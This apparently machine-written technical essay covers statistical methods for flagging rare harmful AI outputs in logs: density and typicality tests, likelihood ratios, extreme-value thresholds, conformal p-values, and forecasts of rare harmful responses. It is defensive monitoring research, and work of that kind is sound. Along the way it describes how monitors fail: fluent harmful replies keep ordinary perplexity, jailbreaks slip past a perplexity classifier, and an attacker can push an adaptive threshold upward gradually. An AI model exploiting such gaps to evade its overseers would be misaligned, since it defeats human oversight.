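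Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Its colour values have roughly the same mean but vary less, so they stay closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is high. Their derivation relies on an approximation and a simplified version of Glow, but it correctly predicted that making an image greyer, which reduces its variance, would raise its likelihood. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, images of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits, so a filter that flagged only improbable images would pass them.

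### Typical sets

A model can give blank images the highest density and yet almost never generate one. This is because probability is density multiplied by volume, and in many dimensions, differences in volume can outweigh differences in density.

In a record of 1,000 independent measurements, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most likely point has every measurement at exactly 0. Its density is about 10²¹⁷ times that of a typical sample, but there is so little space near it that samples almost never land there. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √1,000, or 31.6, from the centre, and the chance of a sample falling within even half that distance is below 10⁻¹³⁸. This shell is the *typical set*, the region where surprisal is close to its average.

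Now suppose some records come from a different source, with measurements that have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5. Their average surprisal under the original model is 1.51 bits per measurement, compared with 2.05 for the model's own samples. Like the house numbers, these records are abnormal even though the model rates them as more likely than normal records. The average surprisal of normal records has a standard deviation of only about 0.03 bits, so the new records are about 17 standard deviations below the normal average.

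Typical sets also make it harder to find harmful outputs by scoring a model's responses with the model that wrote them. Suppose that once in a million replies, the model begins a harmful response and then writes normally. That choice adds about 20 bits of surprisal, or 0.12 bits per token over a 164-token reply. With the σ of 4 bits from the earlier example, the average surprisal per token for replies of that length has a standard deviation of about 0.3 bits, so the one-in-a-million reply can have an ordinary perplexity.

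### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even if a model gives the true density of every record, the low-density records need not be the anomalies, because density depends on how someone chose to represent the data.

If f is an invertible function that re-expresses a record x, the density of the re-expressed record is:

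p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

For records with several dimensions, a determinant that measures the local change in volume replaces |f′(x)|. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

For example, suppose an agent's run times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. One engineer records each time in minutes, and another records its natural logarithm. Both have the same information and a perfect model of it.

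| Run time | Density in minutes | Density in log minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 minutes (0.06 seconds) | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1 minute | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 7 minutes | 0.0009 | 0.006 |

When duration is measured in minutes, the run that ended almost instantly is the most normal of the three and the seven-minute run is the most anomalous. On a log scale, the almost instant run becomes the most anomalous. The distribution doesn't determine which scale to use, so the choice depends on knowledge about agents. For example, an engineer who worries about agents that quit at once should use the log scale.

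Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can make the density the same everywhere, so that no record stands out, or can rank the records by density in nearly any order. A milder problem remains even in fixed coordinates. Hyndman and Frazier (2026) point out in *Anomaly detection using surprisals* that low density can occur in a gap between two clusters of normal data as well as in the tails.

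The argument depends on the principle that, with unlimited data, re-expressing the same information should not change what a detector flags. One can reject this principle and treat choosing good coordinates as part of building a good detector. Le Lan and Dinh would largely agree, but they want the choice made openly. They also acknowledge that engineers rarely choose coordinates to hide anomalies. They discuss concurrent work that attributes the image results to errors in the models, assuming that normal and anomalous data never overlap. They doubt this assumption because the slightest random noise in the images would create some overlap.

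Text is discrete, so the formula above does not apply to it directly. Le Lan and Dinh argue that choices such as how to divide text into tokens cause a similar problem. Suppose two models both give a sentence a total surprisal of 60 bits. One splits it into 12 tokens, which gives an average of 5 bits per token and a perplexity of 32, while the other splits it into 20 tokens, which gives an average of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8. A perplexity threshold chosen for one model is therefore of little use for another that splits text differently.

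### Typicality tests

Researchers have tried three main ways around these problems. The first is to flag records that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test for batches of records. The test computes a batch's average surprisal and measures how far it is from the training data's average, in either direction. To set the threshold, they draw many random batches from normal data held back from training and see how far those batches' averages differ from the training average by chance.

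This test succeeds in several of the cases where plain likelihood failed, and it would easily catch the records with a standard deviation of 0.5. But it assumes that anomalies have an unusual average surprisal, and some do not. In the 1,000-measurement example, a record with every measurement equal to exactly 1 is clearly abnormal, yet it lies on the shell and passes. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that the test cannot reliably detect data whose typical set lies inside the model's own. Such overlap becomes more likely as the model's normal data become more varied, and general chat logs are extremely varied.

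In their experiments, results for the same pair of datasets also differed drastically between types of model. The test still has the coordinate problem, because in coordinates where density is constant every record looks perfectly typical. The batch size, M, also affects whether the test can detect rare harm. A large batch can reveal that a whole log has changed, but one harmful record in it hardly moves the average. With M = 1 the test can flag single records, but it loses the benefit of averaging across records.

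### Likelihood ratios

Another approach compares two models:

score(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

The first model describes normal records, and the second describes features that do little to distinguish normal records from anomalous ones. The score is the first model's density divided by the second's, and a low score is suspicious. Both models assign a blank image a high density, so the division removes much of its advantage. Changing the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

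*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) proposed this method after finding that background statistics can distort raw likelihood. It reports much better results than raw likelihood on images. The paper also studies the problem in bacterial DNA, where a classifier has to recognise sequences from species it has never seen. It cites estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to still-unknown bacteria.

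The method requires choosing a background model, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Plain density scoring also depends on such a guess, because it is equivalent to a ratio with a uniform background. Some guess is unavoidable, since no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified kind of anomaly, according to a result Le Lan and Dinh cite. It is easy to guess poorly with text. If the background model describes general English, a fluent reply with the wrong dose is likely under both models, so its score is unremarkable.

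### Supervised scores

To detect harm, a filter would ideally compare a record's probability under a model of harmful records with its probability under a model of harmless ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both in effect learns the ratio of these probabilities without modelling either kind of text in full. This approach relies on future harm resembling the labelled examples and on the classifier's inputs containing the information needed to recognise it.

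The second assumption fails for the two-feature classifier of Alon and Kamfonas. Its training data included handwritten jailbreaks, but it caught none of the 23 in the test because their perplexity and length were similar to those of ordinary prompts. Even allowing for the small sample, its true recall on such prompts is probably below 12%.

Classifiers that use the text's meaning can do better. *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (2024) describes an earlier system in which a second language model checks the prompts and responses of the first. Its detection rate reached 95% and its false-alarm rate was as low as 7%, depending on the second model. Such a system could detect many more kinds of harm, but even at 7% it would raise about 70,000 false flags in the million-record log. The paper's own detector uses the model's internal activations.

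Likelihood can still help to decide which texts to send to a classifier that needs more compute. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* combines its search for sudden changes with LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, and studies the trade-off between detection, false alarms and the number of calls to LLaMA Guard. This arrangement is sensible if the attacks leave a statistical trace. If a company used it to look for wrong doses, most of the harmful replies would never reach the classifier.

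## Alarm thresholds when the assumed tail is wrong

A common way to set an alarm threshold is to assume that harmless scores follow a normal distribution and flag any score more than a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean in either direction. At four standard deviations, a normal distribution predicts 63 flags per million harmless records. If the scores instead follow Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, or t(4), the same threshold produces about 4,800 flags per million. The t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, which get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. The two distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation, so a company that checked only those would not detect the difference.

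Assuming too heavy a tail is harder to notice than assuming too light a tail. A company that assumes scores follow a t(4) distribution and wants 63 flags per million records would set its threshold at 12.3 standard deviations. If the scores are really normal, a harmful record at 8 standard deviations goes unflagged, even though a harmless record would score that high only about once in 800 trillion. Reviewers see an empty queue, which they could mistake for an absence of harmful outputs, whereas assuming too light a tail would flood them with flags on the first day.

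### Ranking records with a wrong model

Hyndman and Frazier accept that the likelihood model will be wrong, so they use it only to score records. Their method starts with any plausible density f and computes each record's surprisal, s = −log f(y), here with the natural logarithm. It then uses the surprisals themselves, rather than f as is usual, to estimate the probability of a surprisal at least that high. The method flags a record if this estimated probability is at most α, the intended false-alarm rate.

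They offer two estimates. The empirical one is a simple count over the n records in the log:

p(s) = (number of records with surprisal at least s) / n

In a log of 100,000 records, the record with the 50th-highest surprisal gets an empirical probability of 0.0005, whichever model produced the ranking. A normal density and a t(4) density with the same centre both rank records by their distance from that centre, so every record gets the same empirical probability under both, even though the models' own probabilities at four standard deviations differ by a factor of 76.

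The drawback of the empirical method is that it flags a fixed share of records, however many are harmful. With α at 0.001, a million-record log produces 1,000 flags whether the month had no harmful records or 5,000. The method sets how many records get reviewed, but the number of flags doesn't measure how much harm there was. It also cannot give any record a probability below 1/n.

### The generalized Pareto tail

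The second estimate fits a curve to the highest surprisals, so it can extrapolate beyond the largest one. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the theory with the North Sea flood of 1953, after which statisticians had to work out how high the Dutch dykes must be for waves to almost never top them. Few recorded waves had come near that height, so the statisticians had to estimate it from the shape of the tail.

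The theory's central result for this purpose is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Take a high threshold u and look only at the excesses, the amounts by which scores exceed it. As u rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) for nearly all standard distributions, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Hyndman and Frazier choose u so that a share β of the surprisals, usually 10%, lies above it. They then fit the GPD to the excesses and estimate:

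p(s) = β × (1 + ξ(s − u)/ω)^(−1/ξ)

Here ω is the scale, which measures how widely the excesses spread, and ξ is the shape. A positive shape gives a heavy tail that falls as a power of the score, and a negative shape gives a tail with an upper limit. When the shape is 0, the formula becomes β × exp(−(s − u)/ω), an exponential tail. Anthropic also assumes this case, called the Gumbel case, when forecasting rare harmful responses.

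The shape depends on the model that computed the surprisals as well as on the data. Suppose the data follow a t distribution with k degrees of freedom, but the surprisals come from a standard normal density. The surprisal of an observation y is then

s = c + y²/2

where c is a constant. The tail of a t(k) distribution falls as a power of y, so P(|Y| > y) is roughly proportional to y^(−k). A surprisal exceeds c by more than some amount z exactly when |y| exceeds √(2z), which gives

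P(S − c > z) = P(|Y| > √(2z)) ∝ z^(−k/2)

The tail of a GPD with positive shape ξ falls as z^(−1/ξ). Matching the exponents gives 1/ξ = k/2, so ξ = 2/k. Normal surprisals of t(4) data therefore have a shape of 0.5, and those of t(1) data have a shape of 2, so their mean is infinite. The GPD still applies in that case, but Hyndman and Frazier warn that the shape is harder to estimate and extrapolation is less reliable.

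Extreme observations have much lower surprisals under a t(4) density than under a normal density, because for large y the surprisal grows like 5 log y instead of y²/2. Even when the data come from a t(1) distribution, the t(4) surprisals have an exponential tail (shape parameter 0).

Small changes in shape have large effects far above the threshold u. In the table, 10% of surprisals lie above u and the scale is 1. The middle column gives the estimated probability of a surprisal at least 10 above u. The last column gives the excess over u at which a detector must set its alarm to flag 9 harmless records per million, the rate that gave 50% precision in the million-record log.

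| Shape | Probability at an excess of 10 | Excess needed for 9 flags per million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.1 per million | 7.4 |
| 0 | 4.5 per million | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 98 per million | 15.4 |
| 0.2 | 410 per million | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2,800 per million | 209 |

When the shape ξ is fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method, its standard error is about (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of excesses. With 100 excesses and a true shape of 0, the standard error is 0.1, so about one fit in six will give a shape of 0.1 or more. An estimate of 0.1 would typically make the probability at an excess of 10 more than ten times too large, even though the fitted scale then tends to be too low, which offsets part of the error.

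The top 10% of a million-record log contains 100,000 records, which reduces the standard error to about 0.003. Bias then becomes the bigger worry, because the theorem describes a limit and the top 10% may not be far enough into the tail to follow it. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains that a starting threshold that is too high leaves few excesses to fit, while one that is too low mixes ordinary records into the tail. Hyndman and Frazier had the second problem when they fitted the top 20% of surprisals and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The method flagged too few records when the assumed distribution had lighter tails than the data. They recommend fitting the top 10% by default, and a smaller share when the log is large and the target probability is very small.

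### Simulations with known tails

To test both estimates, Hyndman and Frazier drew 1,000 values each from a standard normal, a t(4) and a t(1) distribution. They computed surprisals with a normal density and with a t(4) density, and fitted the GPD to the 100 highest surprisals in each case. For comparison, they took probabilities directly from each assumed density. The next table shows how wrong those direct probabilities can be for an observation of 4 or −4. Its entries are calculated exactly from the standard formulas, without rescaling the t distributions to a standard deviation of 1.

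| Data | True probability of a value at least this far from 0 | Taken directly from the normal density | Taken directly from the t(4) density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.006% | 0.006% | 1.6% |
| t(4) | 1.6% | 0.006% | 1.6% |
| t(1) | 16% | 0.006% | 1.6% |

The empirical and GPD estimates were close to the true values for all three kinds of data, whichever density produced the surprisals. Hyndman and Frazier show this in a plot for observations above 2.5 but give no error rates. The comparison uses only 1,000 values, so it also doesn't test the estimates at probabilities near one in a million.

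Their second experiment used pairs of independent gamma-distributed values, which are positive and skewed to the right. Sample sizes ran from 100 to 10,000, with 1,000 repetitions of each, and the intended false-alarm rate was 1%. They computed surprisals from the correct distribution and from normal, t(4) and exponential distributions. The GPD flagged slightly too many records in small samples. The actual false-alarm rate was 1.3% when the GPD was fitted to only 10 excesses, but it was within 0.1 percentage points of the target with 50 or more. A t(4) model did nearly as well as the correct one, while a normal model was noticeably worse even in large samples.

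Hyndman and Frazier conclude that it is safer to err on the side of heavier tails. This advice concerns the model that ranks the records. A t(4) model does little harm there because the GPD or a count supplies the probabilities afterwards. If a company took its probabilities directly from the t(4) model, its threshold would again be 12.3 standard deviations, and it would miss the record at 8.

In the third experiment, each sample had 990 normal records, split between clusters centred at −4 and 4, and ten anomalies in the gap between them, near 0. Hyndman and Frazier compared their methods with two established detectors. The local outlier factor compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours, and the Hampel identifier measures a record's distance from the median. The results are averages over 500 samples, with α at 1%. "Fitted" means that they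 estimated the two clusters from data that included the anomalies.

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical, fitted clusters | 87.4% | 0.1% |
| Empirical, true clusters | 88.1% | 0.1% |
| GPD, fitted clusters | 95.9% | 0.3% |
| GPD, true clusters | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Local outlier factor | 51.4% | 0.5% |
| Hampel identifier | 0% | 0% |

The Hampel identifier found none of the ten anomalies because they were close to the median, so it scored them as the most normal records. The local outlier factor used 50 neighbours. With 5 or 10, it found almost none of the anomalies, because they were each other's neighbours and looked like a small cluster.

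This test favoured the empirical method because it could flag about ten records per sample and there were exactly ten to find. Had there been 30, its recall could not have exceeded about a third. The GPD has no such limit, which helps explain its higher recall. However, the GPD doesn't always flag more records. On 2,097 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, it flagged 12 and the empirical method flagged 20.

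Hyndman and Frazier also applied their method to French death rates and the careers of Test cricketers, but not to AI system logs. Their real data also lack anomaly labels, so they measured recall only in simulations. The results support the method for scores whose ranking is sound, but they don't establish whether a given score ranks AI outputs soundly.

### When the ranking is wrong

Neither estimate can correct a bad ranking. Suppose someone fits a single normal distribution to the two clusters at −4 and 4. Its density peaks near 0, where the ten anomalies lie, so they get the lowest surprisals in the sample. Even a threshold based on a perfectly estimated tail would then flag the intended number of records but none of the anomalies.

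Skewed data cause a similar failure. In the gamma experiment, a value below 0.001 occurs about twice in a million draws. Under the normal model, that value is only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so it is ranked as ordinary. If the values were agent run times, the detector would miss runs that ended almost immediately. The false-alarm rate would not reveal this, because the empirical method flags the same number of records under either model.

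As a check, Hyndman and Frazier suggest computing surprisals under two or more plausible models and comparing the records each model ranks as most surprising. If the lists mostly agree, the ranking probably doesn't depend much on the choice of model. The check cannot help when all the models miss the same thing, such as a fluent reply that gives the wrong dose.

Pooling different kinds of record also changes what the ranking means. The cricket example is a search for batters who finished an unusual share of their innings without being dismissed, given their scoring rate and the year they started. The typical size of a surprisal depends on the number of innings, and some batters played far more than others. The method flags a batter whose surprisal is unusual among all batters, even if it is normal for a career of that length. An AI company that pooled short chat replies with long agent runs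 would have a worse version of this problem, because total surprisal grows with the number of tokens and the longest runs would fill the top of the list. Using a separate tail for each kind of record would solve this, but each tail needs enough records of its own.

### How many records the estimates need

Hyndman and Frazier's rule of thumb for the empirical estimate is that nα, the expected number of records beyond the threshold, should be at least 10. At nα = 10, the relative standard error of the estimated probability is about 30%. Their rule of thumb for the GPD is that nβ, the number of excesses in the fit, should be at least 50.

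For the target of 9 false flags per million, the first rule requires about 1.1 million records. A formal guarantee that covers every point of the tail at once would require far more. If the ranking is right, the empirical probabilities from n records are all within √(log 40 / (2n)) of the true probabilities, with 95% confidence. That margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 records, and reducing it to 9 in a million would require about 23 billion records.

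The second rule is satisfied by only 500 records when β is 10%, but it comes from the gamma experiment, where the GPD extrapolated tenfold, from the top 10% to the top 1%. Going from 10% to 9 in a million is an extrapolation of more than 11,000-fold. With 50 excesses, the standard error on a shape near 0 is about 0.14, and the table of shapes shows how much an error of that size matters.

Recent applications set similarly cautious targets. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a GPD to the top 2% of scores to find the top 1%. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which monitors data streams for contamination, tests false-alarm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. It notes that the method could in principle reach rates below one over the sample size, but does not test this. A company that wants 9 false flags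 per million is relying on the part of the method with the least evidence.

### SPOT and DSPOT

A live detector cannot wait for a complete log before it sets a threshold. Siffer and colleagues designed a method called SPOT, short for streaming peaks-over-threshold, which keeps adjusting the threshold as scores arrive. It turns the GPD formula around to find the score whose probability is α:

alarm threshold = u + (ω/ξ) × ((β/α)^ξ − 1)

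SPOT begins with a batch of about 1,000 scores, sets u at the 98th percentile and fits the GPD to the scores above it. Each new score then has one of three effects:

- If it is above the alarm threshold, SPOT flags it and leaves it out of the model.
- If it is between u and the alarm threshold, SPOT adds its excess to the data, refits the GPD and updates the alarm threshold.
- If it is below u, SPOT only adds one to the count of records.

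The first fit therefore uses only about 20 excesses, fewer than Hyndman and Frazier would accept, although more accumulate later. Leaving out flagged scores stops an obvious attack from raising the threshold. But some of those scores will be harmless extremes, and excluding them probably makes the fitted tail a little too short.

Siffer and colleagues tested an alarm threshold on 15,000 values of simulated Gaussian noise, with a target false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The threshold approached the correct value of 3.09 as data accumulated, whatever the size of the starting batch. They measured the error in the threshold, but a small error there causes a larger one in the false-alarm rate. A threshold 5% too low would raise that rate from 1 to about 1.7 in 1,000.

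SPOT was also tested on real network traffic containing scans, in which an attacker sends many connection requests to find a way in. The score was the share of such requests in each 50-millisecond window, and α, the intended false-alarm rate, was 1 in 10,000. Flagging all traffic in the windows that triggered an alarm caught 86% of the malicious flows (connections between two machines) and wrongly flagged just under 4% of the harmless ones. Because α applies to windows and the 4% to flows, a company that set α and expected the same false-alarm rate for the records its reviewers see could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

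SPOT assumes that the distribution of the data stays the same over time, although Siffer and colleagues describe it as making no assumption about the distribution. A second version, DSPOT, allows for drift by subtracting the average of the most recent unflagged values from each new value and applying SPOT to the difference. The user chooses how many values to average, and Siffer and colleagues used between 10 and 450 in their tests. Subtracting the average handles a change in the average but not in the spread or the shape of the tail. In a series of magnetic-field measurements from a satellite, large upward peaks stopped after about 8,000 minutes, but DSPOT kept using them to set its upper threshold, which stayed too high. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

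The spacecraft detector instead handles drift by refitting the GPD in each time window that has at least 30 excesses. It blends the new threshold with the old one and limits the change to 5% per window, so one strange window can't move the threshold far. If the scores really double, however, the threshold takes at least 15 windows to catch up, and the detector raises false alarms in the meantime.

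Zohrevand and Glässer point out that adaptive thresholds are also vulnerable to the slow training that worried Axelsson. SPOT does not learn from scores above the alarm threshold, but it learns from every score just below it, so an attacker could raise the threshold step by step.

### A bound on the number of alerts

The number of flags that reviewers can read may be enough to determine the threshold. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) use the probability that a random record is at least as improbable as the one observed, which is the quantity inside the formula for meta-rarity. They flag a record when this probability is β or less. If the records come from the detector's model, each has at most a β chance of being flagged, so the expected number of alerts among N records is at most βN. A company that receives N records a day and can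 review M of them sets β to M/N.

The bound holds whatever the model's shape, so the same β works for any number of different detectors, even if they keep changing. Bridges and colleagues tested it on simulated network traffic with 2,492 detectors, two for each internal address, which together produced 1,565,596 scores in 337 minutes. For one alert per minute, the formula gives a β of about 0.0002. At that β, the detectors averaged 0.64 alerts per minute, compared with about 14 at the conventional value of 0.003 and about 50 at 0.02.

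Detectors can raise a manageable number of alerts and still miss most of an attack. At the lower β, they flagged only 0.4% of the attack's traffic, although 86% of the flags were correct. A version that recalculated β every minute from the current volume had a precision of only 32%. Traffic roughly doubled during the attack, so this version halved the share it would flag just as the attack began. Bridges and colleagues attribute the increase in traffic to how they combined the datasets. They add that a well-informed attacker could increase traffic on purpose to hide in it, and they recommend a separate detector for volume. Even so, the version that recalculated β raised nearly 50 alerts at the start of the attack, enough for someone to notice.

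Some models cannot flag exactly the share of records that the budget allows. If a model has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a threshold below 1/6 flags nothing and a threshold at 1/6 flags a sixth of all records. A language-model judge that gives marks out of ten has the same problem, because the smallest share it can flag is the share that gets the top mark.

The bound holds for every distribution, but it does not protect against assuming the wrong tail. Bridges and colleagues also examined an earlier detector that fits a normal distribution to summaries of real office network traffic. With β at 0.01 and 200 records, they expected two alerts and got more than 60, and they concluded that the real tails were much thicker than the model's. The detector's fitting method had contributed to the mismatch by discarding the most outlying 15% of the data as a precaution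 against unknown attacks. Bridges and colleagues recommend routinely comparing the expected and actual numbers of alerts, since a lasting gap shows that the model no longer fits. A sudden wave of harmful records would also create a gap, so someone still has to read a sample of the flagged records.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods avoid assuming a tail shape by comparing each new record directly with a set of harmless ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this approach for detecting outliers. With n harmless records set aside for calibration and higher scores more suspicious, the p-value of a new record is:

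p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the new record is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration records, the chance that p is α or less is at most α. This holds for any score and any tail.

However, p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless records used for comparison. The company that checked 100,000 records by hand and wanted 9 false flags per million would never flag anything, because its smallest possible p-value is about 10 in a million. It would need about 111,000 harmless records, and even then it could flag only records that scored higher than all of them.

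Bates and colleagues point out that the false-alarm guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a company might have drawn, but the company has only one. With 111,000 calibration records, the actual false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 9 per million and a 5% chance of exceeding 27 per million. Bates and colleagues offer an adjusted p-value that is valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, though this can reduce recall.

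Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different records depend on each other, which matters when a company combines them to test whether a month's log contains anything abnormal. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, should give a false alarm 5% of the time. Bates and colleagues calculate that the rate is 20.5% when there are three times as many new records as calibration records.

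The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the expected share of flags that are false when the p-values share a calibration set, again on average over calibration sets. To flag ten records out of a million with at most half the flags expected to be false, the procedure needs p-values of 5 in a million or less, which requires about 200,000 calibration records.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, address the case where the calibration set is too small. With n calibration scores, the conformal threshold for a rate below 1/(n + 1) is infinite, so they fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the scores and extrapolate. A fitted threshold can easily be too low, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For a target of 9 per million, one option is to split the target in half and estimate the score that 4.5 harmless records per million exceed,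 with an interval that fails at most 4.5 times in a million. This errs heavily towards missing harmful records. The guarantee also depends on the tail assumption again, because the interval's accuracy depends on the GPD. Pasche and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on flood forecasts, where a threshold that is too low is the worse mistake. They also give a version that weights the calibration data to allow for change over time.

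### Records that depend on each other

All these methods are simplest when records are independent, but deployment logs contain retries, long conversations and thousands of runs of the same agent, so extreme scores tend to cluster.

Hyndman and Frazier use French death rates for 172 combinations of age and sex from 1816 to 1999. A surprisal in the top 10% was followed by another the next year 25% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if years were independent. The estimated probability for each record is still sound on average, but because of this dependence the data contain less information than the same number of independent records would, and the GPD fit looks more certain than it is.

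Dependence between anomalies can also help separate them from chance flags. With 29,240 surprisals and α at 1%, Hyndman and Frazier expected about 292 false flags, so they kept a flag only if at least three age groups of the same sex had one in the same year. Wars and epidemics affect many ages at once, whereas chance flags are scattered. The 309 flags that remained coincided with events such as the cholera outbreaks of 1832 and 1849 and the two world wars. A company could give priority to several flags from one account or one version of an agent, but if it discarded all other flags, it would miss harmful outputs that happen only once.

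### Harmful records in the calibration data

Unchecked logs contain some of the anomalies that the detector is supposed to find, and Zohrevand and Glässer distinguish two effects these can have. In masking, anomalies pull the estimated average and spread towards themselves, so that other anomalies no longer stand out. In swamping, they pull the average so far that normal records look anomalous. Hyndman and Frazier recommend fitting the ranking model with robust methods, such as medians, that a few extreme values cannot distort. Robust fitting contributed to the surplus of alerts in the office-network detector, which took its probabilities from the fitted model. It does less harm in Hyndman and Frazier's method, which takes its probabilities from the surprisals of all the records, including outliers.

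*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that contamination usually makes conformal p-values too conservative. Suppose the company calibrates on a whole million-record log, and its ten harmful records have the ten highest scores. With a target false-alarm rate of 9 per million, a new record gets a flag only if no more than eight calibration scores equal or exceed its own, so it must score higher than at least two of the ten harmful records. Almost no harmless record would get a flag, but some harmful ones would be missed too. If harmful records tend to score lower than harmless ones, contamination may instead raise the false-alarm rate.

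Deleting the highest scores without looking at them also removes some harmless records, which makes the harmless tail look shorter than it is and raises the false-alarm rate above the target. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label a small number of the highest-scoring calibration records, such as 50, and remove only the anomalous ones. In their experiments, this improved recall most when the target false-alarm rate was low and the calibration set contained few anomalies. In the example of the ten harmful records, reading the top 50 would find all ten and keep the 40 harmless records that define the tail.

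## Anthropic's forecasts of rare harmful responses

Tail assumptions affect forecasts of a model's risk before release, as well as alarm thresholds. A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no harmful response, but the released model may receive billions of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict from such a test how risky the riskiest later prompts would be. They compared two tail assumptions on the same data. For one kind of forecast, the better assumption was wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, and the worse one by a factor of thousands.

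### Elicitation probabilities

In this section, a record is one query, which consists of a prompt and any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt). A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model produces a specified behaviour in a single answer to it. A log usually holds only one answer per query, which is not enough to estimate p well. If a company sends the same query 1,000 times and gets three harmful answers, it estimates p at 0.3%. A query that has produced only refusals so far may still have a p of one in 10,000, so elicitation probabilities can reveal risk before any harm has occurred.

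Jones and colleagues measure p for m test queries and forecast three risks for a deployment of n queries from the same source:

- The worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

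These measures can differ a lot. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query comes near a 50% chance, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate, so Jones and colleagues convert each one to an elicitation score (with natural logarithms):

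ψ = −log(−log p)

A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, 1% gives −1.53 and 50% gives 0.37. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. This is the exponential tail of the previous section, a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape of 0. To forecast the score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds, set the share to 1/n and solve:

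log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The last step in the paper has log n − b, which is presumably a misprint. Anyone who used it would get very wrong forecasts, such as 99.6% instead of 1.7% in the worked example below.

The fit uses only the ten highest test scores. With 1,000 scores, the share at or above the highest is about one in 1,000, the share at or above the second highest is about two in 1,000, and so on. Jones and colleagues use ordinary least squares to fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these shares. They then read off Q(n) for the chosen deployment size n and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)). Under this fit, −log p follows a power law in n, so every tenfold increase in n divides −log p by the same number.

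Extreme value theory allows tails that are heavier or lighter than exponential in ψ. Jones and colleagues argue for an exponential tail by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as computing power grows. They expect a similar pattern here because drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation. They offer this as intuition, and the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

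### Two curves through the same points

Jones and colleagues use a log-normal baseline, which assumes that −log p is log-normally distributed, or equivalently that ψ is normally distributed. They fit it with the mean and standard deviation of all m scores.

Suppose a test finds that p is one in a million at the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a factor of 1.5. On the Gumbel line, it falls by the same factor for every further tenfold step in rarity. The top 1 in 100,000 is two steps further, so −log p is 9.2/1.5², or 4.1, and p is 1.7%. A normal curve for ψ through the same two points has a mean of −3.86 and a standard deviation of 0.53, and it gives lower forecasts.

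| Rarity of the query | p on the Gumbel line | p on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 16% | 5% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of about three even at one in 10 million, four orders of magnitude beyond the data. The gap is far larger for behaviour frequency, which comes from reading the same curves in the other direction.

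| Threshold for p | Frequency on the Gumbel line | Frequency on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 170 million |
| 50% | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 1.2 quadrillion |

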